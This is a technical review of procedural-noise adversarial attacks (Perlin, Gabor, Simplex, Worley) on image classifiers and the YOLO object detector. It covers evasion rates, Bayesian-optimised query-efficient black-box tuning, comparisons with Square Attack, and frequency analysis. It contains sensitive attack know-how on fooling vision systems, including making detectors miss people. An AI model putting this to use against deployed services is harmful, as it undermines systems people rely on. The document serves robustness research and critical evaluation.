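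Because of the two peaks, an average rate poorly predicts whether an attack will work on any particular photograph. Trying a second pattern helps mainly with images between the peaks. An attacker who needs one specific picture to be misclassified may therefore fail, but this variation between images doesn't matter for disrupting a service that handles millions of them.

### Which wrong labels appear

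Most patterns scatter images over many categories, so they probably don't fool the classifier simply by looking like something else. Co and colleagues tested this by finding the most common wrong label for each pattern. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the classifier gave that label to at most 9% of the images, and for about 80% of the Perlin patterns, to at most 10%. The cat that became a "shower curtain" does fit the resemblance explanation, since the pattern looks like printed fabric.

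There are exceptions. With the strongest Gabor pattern, Inception v3 labels 37.8% of the fooled images "window screen", nearly 1,200 of the 5,000 photographs. Another Gabor pattern has almost the same evasion rate, 58.9%, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounts for only 6.0% of the images it fools. So a pattern can be about as effective without resembling any one category. Perlin patterns produce particular labels more often, especially "brain coral" but also "maze" and "shower curtain".

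An attacker could use such patterns to push many images towards "window screen" or "brain coral", but could not choose the target label freely, because the available labels depend on what the noise looks like.

### Missed people in an object detector

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds. Co and colleagues tested YOLO v3, a fast detector, on 1,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They again used a budget of 16 and random parameters, with 1,000 patterns each of Perlin, Gabor and random noise.

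A box counts as correct here if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two into a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of object, then averages those scores.

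Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the mAP, while random noise left it at about 0.34. Gabor noise did less damage than Perlin noise on average, but the most damaging pattern was a Gabor pattern, which lowered the mAP to 0.09.

For people, the most common object in the dataset, recall fell sharply under Perlin noise while precision rose slightly, by less than 0.10. Co and colleagues conclude that the detector was making fewer predictions and mostly missed people altogether. This is the natural reading, but the scores for "person" do not quite prove it, because labelling a person as a dog would also lower recall for people, and the false box would count against precision for dogs, not people.

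The scores changed differently for other objects. For zebras, precision, recall and mAP all fell, so the detector both missed real zebras and reported false ones. For backpacks, books and toasters, all three scores rose, but this may be due to chance because these objects were rare in the test images.

Co and colleagues argue that the damage to object detection points to a general sensitivity to small perturbations, because detection also requires finding where objects are. They see the result as evidence against the simple explanation that the added texture might drown out the object's own, since classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The argument is suggestive but inconclusive, because a detector could also use texture to find objects.

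A later test found a comparable effect, but with a much stronger pattern. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, added one Perlin pattern to 999 COCO images of vehicles and ran YOLOv5 on them. At the same overlap threshold of 0.5, the mAP fell 43%, from 0.486 to 0.278. When the average also included stricter thresholds, it fell from 0.289 to 0.164. Their formula keeps only the sign of the noise, so with their budget of 30, every pixel value changes by the full 30 unless it reaches the end of the scale. They did not test random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the pattern's structure.

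### Do Simplex and Worley noise work better?

Yan and colleagues claim that Simplex and Worley noise outperform earlier procedural attacks, including Perlin noise. They tested all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of 0.0465 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 12 on the usual 0-to-255 scale) and counted errors against the true label.

In this attack experiment, the three Simplex patterns have evasion rates of 58% to 61% on VGG-19 and about 54% on ResNet-50. The two Worley patterns reach 62% to 63% on VGG-19 and 61% to 62% on ResNet-50. A network designed by automated search is the hardest to fool, with rates between 35% and 42%. Yan and colleagues give numbers only for their own patterns and plot the results for Perlin and Gabor noise.

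They do report an accuracy for every pattern in a second experiment, which tests defences and includes Inception v3 without any defence. The noise settings are supposed to be the same as in the attack experiment. The table below converts these accuracies into error rates and compares them with the attack results.

| Pattern on undefended Inception v3 | Errors, attack experiment | Errors, defence experiment |
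|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Chart only | 22.0% |
| Gabor | Chart only | 42.2% |
| Perlin | Chart only | 46.6% |
| Simplex, 2 dimensions | 49.4% | 27.1% |
| Simplex, 3 dimensions | 49.0% | 27.3% |
| Simplex, 4 dimensions | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| Worley, 50 points | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| Worley, 100 points | 63.4% | 67.7% |

The defence experiment supports the claim for Worley noise but contradicts it for Simplex noise. Inception v3's accuracy is 53.4% under Perlin noise and only 32.3% under Worley noise with 100 points. Under four-dimensional Simplex noise it is 73.3%, close to its 78.0% under ordinary Gaussian noise. By these numbers, Simplex noise is much weaker than both Perlin and Gabor noise.

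The two experiments also give different error rates for four-dimensional Simplex noise, 50.7% in one and 26.7% in the other, a gap of 24 points. A typing error is unlikely, since the other two Simplex patterns show nearly the same gap. In the defence experiment, the three accuracies of undefended Inception v3 under Simplex noise are whole multiples of 0.1%, which would fit a smaller test on 1,000 images. But the standard error would then be only about 1.4 points, too small to explain the gap.

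The gap more likely comes from how the noise was scaled than from differences in software or possibly in the copies of Inception v3. Raw Simplex values are tiny, so a program that amplifies them less would produce a much fainter pattern within the same budget. The software and model differences alone do not explain the gap well, because the Worley rates moved the other way, and by only 4 to 8 points. Yan and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so the strength of Simplex noise on ImageNet is still unclear.

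The evidence for Worley noise is stronger. It causes more errors than Perlin noise in the one table that gives both, and its error rate is high in both experiments. Even with a budget of 12, Worley noise with 100 points does better on Inception v3 than the median Perlin pattern of Co and colleagues with a budget of 16. But the comparison is with a single Perlin setting, and the strongest and weakest random Perlin settings differ by more than 40 percentage points, so it does not show that Worley noise would beat a well-chosen Perlin pattern.

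Yan and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. Both new patterns lowered the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-56 more than Perlin noise did. Accuracy was 63.3% under Perlin noise, 51.6% under Worley noise with 100 points and 48.0% under four-dimensional Simplex noise. The comparison may be unfair to Perlin noise, because they reduced the grid step of the Simplex noise from 40 pixels to 4 for these small images but mention no such change for Perlin noise, whose grid spacing of 60 pixels is almost twice the width of the image.

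Another reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 results is that the three Simplex evasion rates for VGG-19 (0.3456, 0.3486 and 0.3738) match those for a quite different network to four decimal places. Two networks are unlikely to agree so closely three times, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

### Visible patterns and old networks

A pattern can still be visible at a budget of 16. It can brighten some bands by 16 levels and darken neighbouring ones by 16, creating a difference of 32 levels, or an eighth of the whole brightness range. This is easy to see in a clear sky or on a plain wall, though it may go unnoticed in fur or foliage. Co and colleagues justify the workshop paper's budget of 12 as a change of less than 5% of the range, but that budget allows a difference of almost 10% between bands. Neither paper reports asking people whether they notice the patterns. The results therefore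 apply best where nobody inspects the images closely, or where a visible texture would not arouse suspicion.

The networks are also old. VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and IRv2 date from 2014 to 2016, and no published study appears to have repeated the main experiment on convolutional classifiers from 2023 or later. (Transformers, which process images differently, are a separate matter.)

The closest evidence for a newer convolutional design comes from ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark that applies ten synthetic corruptions, including Perlin noise, to ImageNet photographs. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) introduced it in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They chose corruptions that look unlike those in the standard benchmark, because models often do well on that benchmark after training on distortions that resemble its corruptions.

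*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports results on this benchmark for ConvNeXt, a family of modernised convolutional networks. The smallest version listed misclassifies 17.9% of clean images and 40.0% of corrupted ones. The largest, which was trained on extra data, misclassifies 12.2% and 27.1%. These newer networks still lose considerable accuracy to synthetic disturbances, though the larger ones lose less. The benchmark averages error over all ten corruptions and does not use a budget of 16, so these rates do not measure ConvNeXt's performance against the patterns of Co and colleagues.

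More recent attacks with Perlin noise mostly target older networks. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) uses the noise to draw artificial clouds on aerial and satellite images, and attacks networks ranging from AlexNet (2012) to RegNetX (2020). *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses it to draw fog, and tests eight classifiers of aerial and satellite images. For one of them, again ResNet-50, the study maps the image regions that most influence a prediction. Without fog, the prediction depends mainly on the object itself, such as an aeroplane, but adding fog shifts much of the influence to other parts of the image.

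## How many queries does tuning a pattern take?

To improve on a random draw, an attacker can tune the noise parameters to the target. Co and colleagues tuned them for each image separately against Inception v3. They fooled the network on 91.6% of the images it had classified correctly, with an average of 7 queries per success.

The search takes few queries because it tunes only four parameters. For an attacker without the network's weights, the simplest way to choose a change is to nudge each value in turn and watch the output. One step of this takes four extra queries with the noise parameters and 268,203 with the pixel values of an Inception v3 image (299 × 299 × 3). Attacks on pixels can avoid most of these queries by nudging many values at once in random directions, but the resulting estimates are noisy. Such attacks usually need hundreds or thousands of queries per image, according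 to *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024).

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next pattern

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems with few parameters and measurements that take a lot of time or other resources. It builds a statistical model that predicts the score of every parameter setting, including untried ones, and uses the predictions to choose the next query. In an attack on one image, the score is the probability of the true label, so lower is better.

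The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores as correlated, normally distributed quantities. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated. Co and colleagues use the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

$$k(r)=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell},$$

where r is the distance between the two settings and ℓ is a length-scale. The correlation is 1 at distance zero, 0.52 at distance ℓ and 0.14 at 2ℓ. Similar settings therefore have similar predicted scores, and the score may vary smoothly but in almost any shape.

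Let y be the list of scores measured so far. For an untried setting θ, the model predicts a mean m and a variance v:

$$m(\theta)=\mathbf{k}(\theta)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\eta^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$v(\theta)=k(0)-\mathbf{k}(\theta)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\eta^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(\theta).$$

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, **k**(θ) contains those between θ and each tried setting, and η² accounts for measurement noise. These are the standard formulas, which Cheng and colleagues also use. Co and colleagues print the mean with the opposite sign and without the factor **k**(θ). Without that factor, the formula would produce a list of numbers instead of one prediction.

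The optimiser then has to weigh settings with a good predicted score against settings it knows little about. Co and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it does not beat it:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta)=\sqrt{v}\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma)+\varphi(\gamma)\big],\qquad \gamma=\frac{y_{\text{best}}-m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The next query uses the setting with the highest value.

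Suppose the attacker has tried one setting, and it scored −1 on a scale where untried settings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the measurement has no noise, the formulas give these predictions:

| Distance from the tried setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 ℓ | −0.83 | 0.56 | 0.148 |
| 0.75 ℓ | −0.68 | 0.74 | 0.160 |
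| 1 ℓ | −0.52 | 0.85 | 0.154 |
| 2 ℓ | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.105 |
| Very far | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

Repeating the same setting cannot improve the result, and the model can't predict the score at a distant one. The best choice is about three quarters of a length-scale away, where the score is probably still good but uncertain enough that it could be better. The optimiser measures the score there, updates the model and repeats. Choosing each setting and updating the model happen on the attacker's own machine and use no queries.

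### Tuning one pattern for many images

For a universal attack, the score is the pattern's evasion rate on a small training set. Co and colleagues tuned patterns on 50 to 500 images and then tested them on 5,000 other images, again with Inception v3 and a budget of 16. This attack uses only the classifier's top label.

| Training images | Perlin, training images | Perlin, other images | Gabor, training images | Gabor, other images |
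|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| 125 | 77.6% | 70.2% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| 250 | 71.6% | 71.2% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 64.8% | 62.4% |

Fifty images are enough to find a Perlin pattern that does about 14 points better than the median random one. The rate on those 50 images overstates the pattern's performance, partly because the optimiser picked a pattern that happened to suit them, but the pattern still works well on new images.

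The tuned patterns are hardly better than the best random ones. Of the 1,000 random Perlin patterns, the top 2% had evasion rates of at least 70.2%, and the best reached about 73%. The best tuned Gabor pattern beats the best random one by only 0.6 points, within the margin of error.

Co and colleagues count each evaluation of the whole training set as one query, so an attacker submits more images than the reported number of queries. Bayesian optimisation found its best pattern within 100 such evaluations, which means up to 5,000 submitted images with the smallest training set and up to 50,000 with the largest. This matters little to an attacker who then adds the pattern to a million photographs, since those need no further queries.

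Simple random search might do almost as well as Bayesian optimisation with the same number of queries. A set of 100 random Perlin patterns has an 87% chance of containing at least one from the top 2%, and the attacker could look for it by testing all 100 on the same training images. Co and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they do compare Bayesian optimisation with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows estimated gradients and here restarts from a new random point whenever it gets stuck. L-BFGS needed up to 250 evaluations. Its Perlin patterns reached 69.7% to 70.8% with three of the training sets and 71.5% with the fourth, where it did better than Bayesian optimisation.

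### Tuning a pattern for one image

Tuning helps more when the attacker wants to fool the network on one particular image. The following table shows results on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. The success rate excludes images that the network already misclassified, and the average number of queries covers successes only. The last column adds the queries used on failures, assuming that the attacker uses every allowed query before giving up on an image.

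| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per image, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 15 |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 80 |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 | 117 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 | 196 |
| Gabor, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 83.1% | 9.8 | 25 |
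| Gabor, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 83.6% | 10.9 | 173 |
| Gabor, random parameters | 1,000 | 86.1% | 62.2 | 193 |

(The text of the paper gives 78.3% for the first Gabor row, but also says that success stayed above 83%, which fits the table.)

Random Perlin patterns take an average of 36.3 queries, although a typical pattern fools the network on about half of all images. A few resistant images can account for most of that average, even if the typical image needs only a couple of tries. If a share p of the patterns works on an image, the attacker needs about 1/p tries on average. Suppose that half of the patterns work on each of 99 images, and only one in 1,000 works on the hundredth. The first 99 images take an average of 2 tries each and the last takes 1,000, so the average over all 100 is about 12.

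The figure of 36.3 is also somewhat too high for this experiment. Co and colleagues divided 1,000 by the number of patterns that worked on each image, which gives 1,000 tries if only one pattern works. An attacker who tests the patterns in random order would find that one after about 500 tries on average. Their claimed fivefold improvement, from 36.3 to 7.0, also compares a limit of 1,000 tries with a limit of 100, and the lower limit excludes the slowest successes from the average.

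The last column gives the total number of queries per image. With a limit of 1,000 queries, tuning lowers this number by only about a third, because most of the queries go to images on which the attack never succeeds. But a tuned attack can stop after 100 queries and still succeed on as many images as 1,000 random patterns do, which lowers the number from 117 to 15.

Random Perlin noise also needs unusually few queries for a label-only attack, though only with a fairly large perturbation budget. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, puts the usual number for label-only attacks at thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the strongest attacks that use the classifier's output probabilities. The tuned Perlin attack also uses these probabilities.

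The results for L-BFGS are a weak benchmark. With Gabor noise, it fooled the network on 44.7% of images with an average of 6.0 queries, whether the limit was 100 or 1,000 queries. If it had really restarted from new random settings, it should have fooled the network on many more images with the extra 900 queries, since random settings alone reach 86.1%.

### The hundredfold claim

Co and colleagues claim a 100-fold improvement in query efficiency over existing methods. They compare their attack with a 2018 method by Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry, which uses queries to estimate the gradient over the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues reduce the number of queries by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and is similar for neighbouring pixels. They call their method a bandit attack, after the branch of optimisation it draws on.

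| Query limit | Perlin, success rate | Perlin, queries per success | Bandit, success rate | Bandit, queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 36.7% | 29.0 |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 73.6% | 224 |
| 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 96.9% | 888 |

The factor of 100 comes from dividing 888 by 8.4, which compares attacks with different limits and success rates. The bandit attack fails on 3.1% of images, compared with 7.2% for Perlin noise, and its average includes the many queries it needed for the hardest images.

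With the same limit of 1,000 queries, the ratio is about 27, and the Perlin attack also succeeds on far more images. But the two averages cover different images, because each includes only the attack's successes. When failures are included, the bandit attack uses about 429 queries per image and the Perlin attack about 80, a ratio of roughly 5. With a limit of 100, the ratio is also about 5. The Perlin attack is clearly better at both limits, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whether failures are included.

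### Other query-limited attacks and transfer attacks

Yan and colleagues compared their Simplex and Worley patterns, which need no queries, with attacks that could make a limited number. On VGG-19, they allowed two versions of the SimBA attack 1,000 queries per image and the Parsimonious attack 500. They report that their patterns had higher evasion rates, although they show the ImageNet results only in a chart.

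SimBA is a weak baseline under these conditions. At each step, it tries a small change in one direction and keeps the change if it helps. In the version that works on single pixel values, 1,000 queries can change less than 1% of the image. Measurements on another network also suggest that the limit was too low. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, found that SimBA needed a median of 1,021 queries for its successes on Inception v3, so with a limit of 1,000 it would have fooled the network on fewer than half of the images.

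Yan and colleagues compared Worley and Simplex noise with transfer attacks, using 10,000 images and a budget of about 12. They computed the transfer perturbations from the weights of Inception v3 with three white-box methods, each of which succeeded on roughly 90% of images against that model. On VGG-19, the evasion rates of the three methods fell to 29.2%, 39.4% and 40.0%, compared with 62.1% for Worley noise and 61.2% for Simplex noise.

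In Co and colleagues' experiments, VGG-19 misclassified 29.4% of images without any perturbation, so the weakest of the three methods apparently had almost no effect. The result shows that procedural noise can beat a simple transfer attack without a substitute model, but it is little evidence of how the noise compares with stronger transfer attacks, such as those that compute a perturbation on several networks at once.

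### Does the advantage survive Square Attack?

A stronger opponent appeared soon afterwards. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described a black-box attack that reads probabilities and searches at random:

1. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, every stripe is randomly brighter or darker by the full budget.
2. It picks a square at a random position and makes the perturbation inside it constant in each colour channel, again at plus or minus the full budget.
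3. It keeps the change if the true label's lead over the strongest wrong label shrinks, and otherwise undoes it.
4. It repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller squares. On Inception v3, the first squares are about 67 pixels wide.

The starting stripes resemble procedural noise, since a short program can draw them without any knowledge of the network. They fooled a version of VGG-16 on the first query for at least half of the images. On ResNet-50, starting with stripes instead of random noise lowered the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73, so the stripes help mainly with the easier images.

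The next table compares the tuned Perlin attack with Square Attack and newer methods. RIBA, which Krone and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains a small model to predict how well a perturbation will work and uses it to improve the perturbation between queries. All the networks are convolutional except ViT-B/16, which is a transformer. All averages and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Attack and source | Network | Budget | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
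|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Perlin, Co and colleagues | Inception v3 | 16 | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | Not given |
| Square, Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Square, Andriushchenko and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| Square, Andriushchenko and colleagues | VGG-16 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Square, Krone and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
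| RIBA, Krone and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Square, Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA, Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The tuned Perlin attack fails on about 1 in 14 images, while Square Attack fails on fewer than 1 in 200, even with a smaller budget.

The Perlin attack still has the lowest average number of queries, but the averages overstate the gap because Square Attack's includes images on which the Perlin attack would probably fail. Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries for the most difficult 5% of images on Inception v3. Without those images, its overall average falls from 221 to about 86. That is still roughly ten times the Perlin attack's 8.4, but some of the difference must come from the Perlin attack's larger budget.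 Difficult images also raised Square Attack's average in a related experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. When they counted only images on which three different attacks all succeeded, Square Attack's average on Inception v3 fell from 1,100 queries to 352.

No published study appears to compare tuned Perlin noise and Square Attack with the same budget and images. Tuned Perlin noise is probably still faster on Inception v3 for an attacker with a few dozen queries and a budget of 16. On VGG-16, it could save few queries, because Square Attack usually needs only one. Co and colleagues tested per-image tuning only on Inception v3, so the number of queries it needs on transformers is unknown. Square Attack's median query count on the transformer is more than three times its median on Inception v3, and Krone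 and colleagues suggest that this is because its stripes were designed for convolutional networks.

Bayesian optimisation can also work without procedural noise. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, searching a space with fewer dimensions than the image. With a limit of 1,000 queries and a smaller perturbation budget, apparently 8, it succeeded on 94.1% of images with an average of 104 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 76.8% under the same conditions. Their own method also uses a substitute network's predictions as a first guess at the target's, which raised the success rate only to 94.4% but lowered the average to 81 queries. An attacker can therefore achieve a success rate similar to the Perlin attack's with a much fainter perturbation, but needs more queries.

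### Where four parameters run out

Raising the limit from 100 queries to 1,000 increased the tuned Perlin attack's success rate by only 1.2 points. Co and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of patterns the noise function can produce. If no Perlin pattern fools the network on a particular image, more queries cannot help. Changing a parameter also changes the whole pattern, so the attacker cannot keep a part that works and adjust the rest. Square Attack can do this because each step changes only one square.

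The true ceiling may be somewhat higher than 92.8%, however. On Gabor noise, Bayesian optimisation also levelled off, at 83.6%, but random patterns succeeded on 86.1% of images with the same limit. Some images therefore had a working pattern that the optimiser missed, and the same may be true of Perlin noise. An attacker could also reshuffle Perlin noise's table of gradients to get new patterns with the same four parameters.

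Co and colleagues suggest adding parameters, for example by using other colour maps. This would make more patterns available but slow the search. The attack is fast because a randomly chosen pattern already has a good chance of success, and the new patterns might work on fewer images without tuning.

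## Are the effective patterns low in frequency?

Only some of the procedural noise patterns that fool classifiers are low in frequency, although procedural noise is often described that way. In the main experiment of Co and colleagues, Gabor patterns were more effective with broad stripes, while Perlin patterns were usually more effective with thin bands. The group uses "low-frequency" and "high-frequency" to describe the spacing of edges, whereas Fourier analysis splits a pattern into sine waves. The pattern's spectrum shows how much of its energy, the sum of its squared values, is at each frequency. Neither of the group's two papers reports a spectrum, but the noise parameters allow a rough estimate.

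### Opposite trends in Gabor and Perlin noise

Co and colleagues correlated each noise parameter with the universal evasion rate across the 1,000 random patterns of each kind. A correlation of 1 means the rate rises in a straight line with the parameter, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Parameter | A larger value gives | Correlation with the evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor λ | Broader stripes | At least 0.52 on every network, 0.90 on the adversarially trained one |
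| Gabor σ, ω, ξ | Larger kernels, another direction, more directions | At most 0.16 |
| Perlin φ_sine | Thinner bands | Moderately high on the four ordinary networks |
| Perlin Ω | More fine detail | Moderate and negative |
| Perlin λx, λy | Larger hills | At most 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.52 does not mean that the rate keeps rising as the stripes get broader. Suppose that patterns below some threshold of λ are weak and all the others are equally strong. If the threshold is at a share p of the range and λ is uniformly distributed, the correlation is

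$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.52 for p = 0.1. The lowest of the reported correlations could therefore arise even if only the finest tenth of the patterns were weak, those with stripes that repeat every 22 to 30 pixels or less. But a threshold cannot produce a correlation above 0.87, so on the adversarially trained network the rate must rise more gradually.

The kernel window is a further complication, because the longer paper fixes its size but does not report it. If the size is close to the workshop paper's 23 pixels, a stripe pattern with a period of 150 pixels does not fit inside, and the kernel is a blob without stripes. Increasing λ further would then change almost nothing.

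Thin Perlin bands also did more damage to the object detector YOLO v3, where φ_sine had a correlation below −0.72 with each of precision, recall and mAP. Broad Gabor stripes did not do more damage to the detector than thin ones. Their λ correlated with precision at 0.4 but not notably with recall or mAP, so broader stripes mainly led to fewer false boxes.

The adversarially trained network is an exception, because coarse patterns of both kinds worked better on it. Co and colleagues suggest that its training examples, which came from gradient-based attacks, contained mostly fine perturbations and so left it vulnerable to coarse ones. This explanation fits a later finding in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more low-frequency energy than those computed on an ordinary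 model.

### The published Gabor patterns in cycles per image

The workshop paper shows five of its most effective Gabor patterns with their parameters. The table gives each pattern's frequency in cycles per image, assuming λ is the stripe period in pixels, and compares it with the Nyquist limit.

| Network | Image width | Stripe period | Cycles per image | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
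| Inception v3 | 299 pixels | 2.93 pixels | 102 | 68% |
| Inception v3 | 299 pixels | 3.12 pixels | 96 | 64% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 pixels | 3.46 pixels | 65 | 58% |
| VGG-19 | 224 pixels | 4.86 pixels | 46 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 pixels | 8.45 pixels | 27 | 24% |

Each of these frequencies is the centre of a narrow range, because a striped patch that fades out also contains some neighbouring frequencies. If σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian in pixels, the finest pattern's energy is centred on 102 cycles with a standard deviation of about 7, and the coarsest pattern's is centred on 27 cycles with a standard deviation of about 4. None of the five patterns is low-frequency in the Fourier sense.

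However, the workshop paper tested no coarse stripes, so its results don't show that fine ones work better. Its largest λ is 9, so every pattern has at least 25 cycles on a 224-pixel image. Within this range the period made little difference. Co and colleagues found a weak correlation between λ and evasion on Inception v3, and on ResNet-50 they saw no relation between λ and the average change in probabilities. The experiment does show that a pattern can be effective without coarse stripes, since the median pattern changed more than half of VGG-19's predictions.

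The longer paper has the opposite gap, with few high-frequency patterns. Its λ is uniformly distributed up to 299 pixels, so half of the Gabor patterns have nominally fewer than 2 cycles per image, and only a tenth have more than 10. One paper finds that a longer period helps and the other that it hardly matters, but both findings can be correct because the frequencies tested overlap so little. An attacker could not use either finding to choose between, say, 5 and 50 cycles per image.

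### How fine are the Perlin bands?

For Perlin noise, the frequency varies across the image. The sine colour map completes one cycle whenever the underlying noise S changes by 1/φ_sine, so the number of cycles per pixel at a given point is

$$f(x,y)=\phi_{\text{sine}}\,|\nabla S(x,y)|,$$

where |∇S| is the slope of the noise, its steepest change per pixel. Because the slope differs from place to place, the spectrum is broad, whereas a Gabor pattern with one direction has most of its energy near one frequency.

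For one octave of the Perlin noise that Yan and colleagues used, with its grid spacing of 60 pixels and φ_sine of 36, the frequency at a grid point is

$$f=\frac{36}{60}=0.6\ \text{cycles per pixel},$$

or 134 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The limit is 112. The slope is usually somewhat lower elsewhere. Its root-mean-square value over a whole grid square, averaged over random gradient directions, is about 0.88/60 per pixel, which corresponds to 119 cycles per image and is still above the limit.

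Many of these bands are therefore subject to aliasing. Along a row of pixels, a wave with 0.6 cycles per pixel takes the same values as one with 0.4, so its bands appear 2.5 pixels apart instead of 1.7. The change in scale can be much larger. A wave with 0.9 cycles per pixel looks like one with 0.1, and its bands appear 10 pixels apart. Diagonal bands are less affected. At 45 degrees, a frequency of 0.6 is only 0.42 cycles per pixel along each axis, which the pixel grid can represent.

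The result also depends on whether the program rescales the noise before taking the sine. One-octave noise with gradients of length 1 stays between −0.71 and 0.71, a range of 1.41. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would divide the frequency by at most 1.41, giving 0.42 cycles per pixel at the grid points. If the program also multiplied by π instead of 2π inside the sine, this would fall to 0.21. Even then, the bands near the grid points would repeat every 4.7 pixels, or 48 times across the image. Rescaling the noise to run from −1 to 1 would instead make the bands finer than the printed formula does. In all these cases, this Perlin pattern has a large share of fine bands.

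Fineness alone does not explain why Perlin noise works. Raising φ_sine and adding octaves both make the bands finer, but a higher φ_sine goes with a higher evasion rate, and more octaves go with a lower one. A higher φ_sine adds bands along the same contours, whereas extra octaves break the contours into short, twisting pieces. The length and continuity of the bands may therefore matter as well as their thinness. Co and colleagues similarly read the negative correlation between octaves and evasion rate as a sign that some effective patterns have fewer curves and details.

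A single best frequency would not explain the trends either. Most of the random Gabor patterns are nominally very coarse, and most of the random Perlin patterns very fine. If the networks were most sensitive to some frequency in between, finer stripes should have helped Gabor noise and wider bands should have helped Perlin noise. The correlations show the opposite on the ordinary networks. Uncertainty about the kernel window and the rescaling weakens this argument, since the true frequencies may differ from the nominal ones. Measuring a network's sensitivity directly would require noise restricted to narrow frequency bands.

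### Hard edges add finer waves

The last step of the program can also change the spectrum. If it keeps only the sign of each value, a sine wave becomes

$$\operatorname{sgn}(\sin\theta)=\frac4\pi\left(\sin\theta+\frac{\sin3\theta}{3}+\frac{\sin5\theta}{5}+\cdots\right).$$

The hard edges require added waves at odd multiples of the sine's frequency, called odd harmonics. Even multiples are absent because the flattened wave reverses its sign after half a period, while a wave at an even multiple repeats its value. Amplifying the sine and clipping its peaks preserves this symmetry, so it also adds only odd harmonics.

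Keeping only the sign of a sine wave leaves 81% of the resulting pattern's energy at the original frequency. The third harmonic has 9%, the fifth 3%, and all the others together about 7%. Clipping moves less energy to the harmonics. Doubling the sine and then cutting it off at its original height leaves 95% at the original frequency.

In a sign-only version of stripes that repeat only twice across the image, about 3% of the energy is above 28 cycles per image. With a budget of 16, this part alone has a root-mean-square size of 2.7 grey levels, which is small but concentrated at the edges of the stripes. A network that makes errors under broad, hard-edged stripes might therefore be reacting to the edges rather than the stripes. Blurring the edges while keeping the stripes equally strong would help to separate the two explanations.

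Harmonics of fine stripes can exceed the highest frequency the grid can show and appear as lower frequencies. The third harmonic of the finest published Gabor pattern would have 306 cycles per image, about twice the limit. Given the direction of the stripes, it would appear as a wave with about 73 cycles, coarser than the original pattern's 102. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the program scales the pattern.

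### What "low-frequency" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from using "low-frequency" for three different properties. In the Fourier sense, it means that most of the energy is in waves with few cycles per image. People may also use it for a smooth layout, where the bands continue over long distances and bend gently, even if they are thin. The term can also suggest that a pattern has few free parameters, because smooth functions often need few numbers to describe them. The patterns tested so far all have few parameters but differ in the other two properties.

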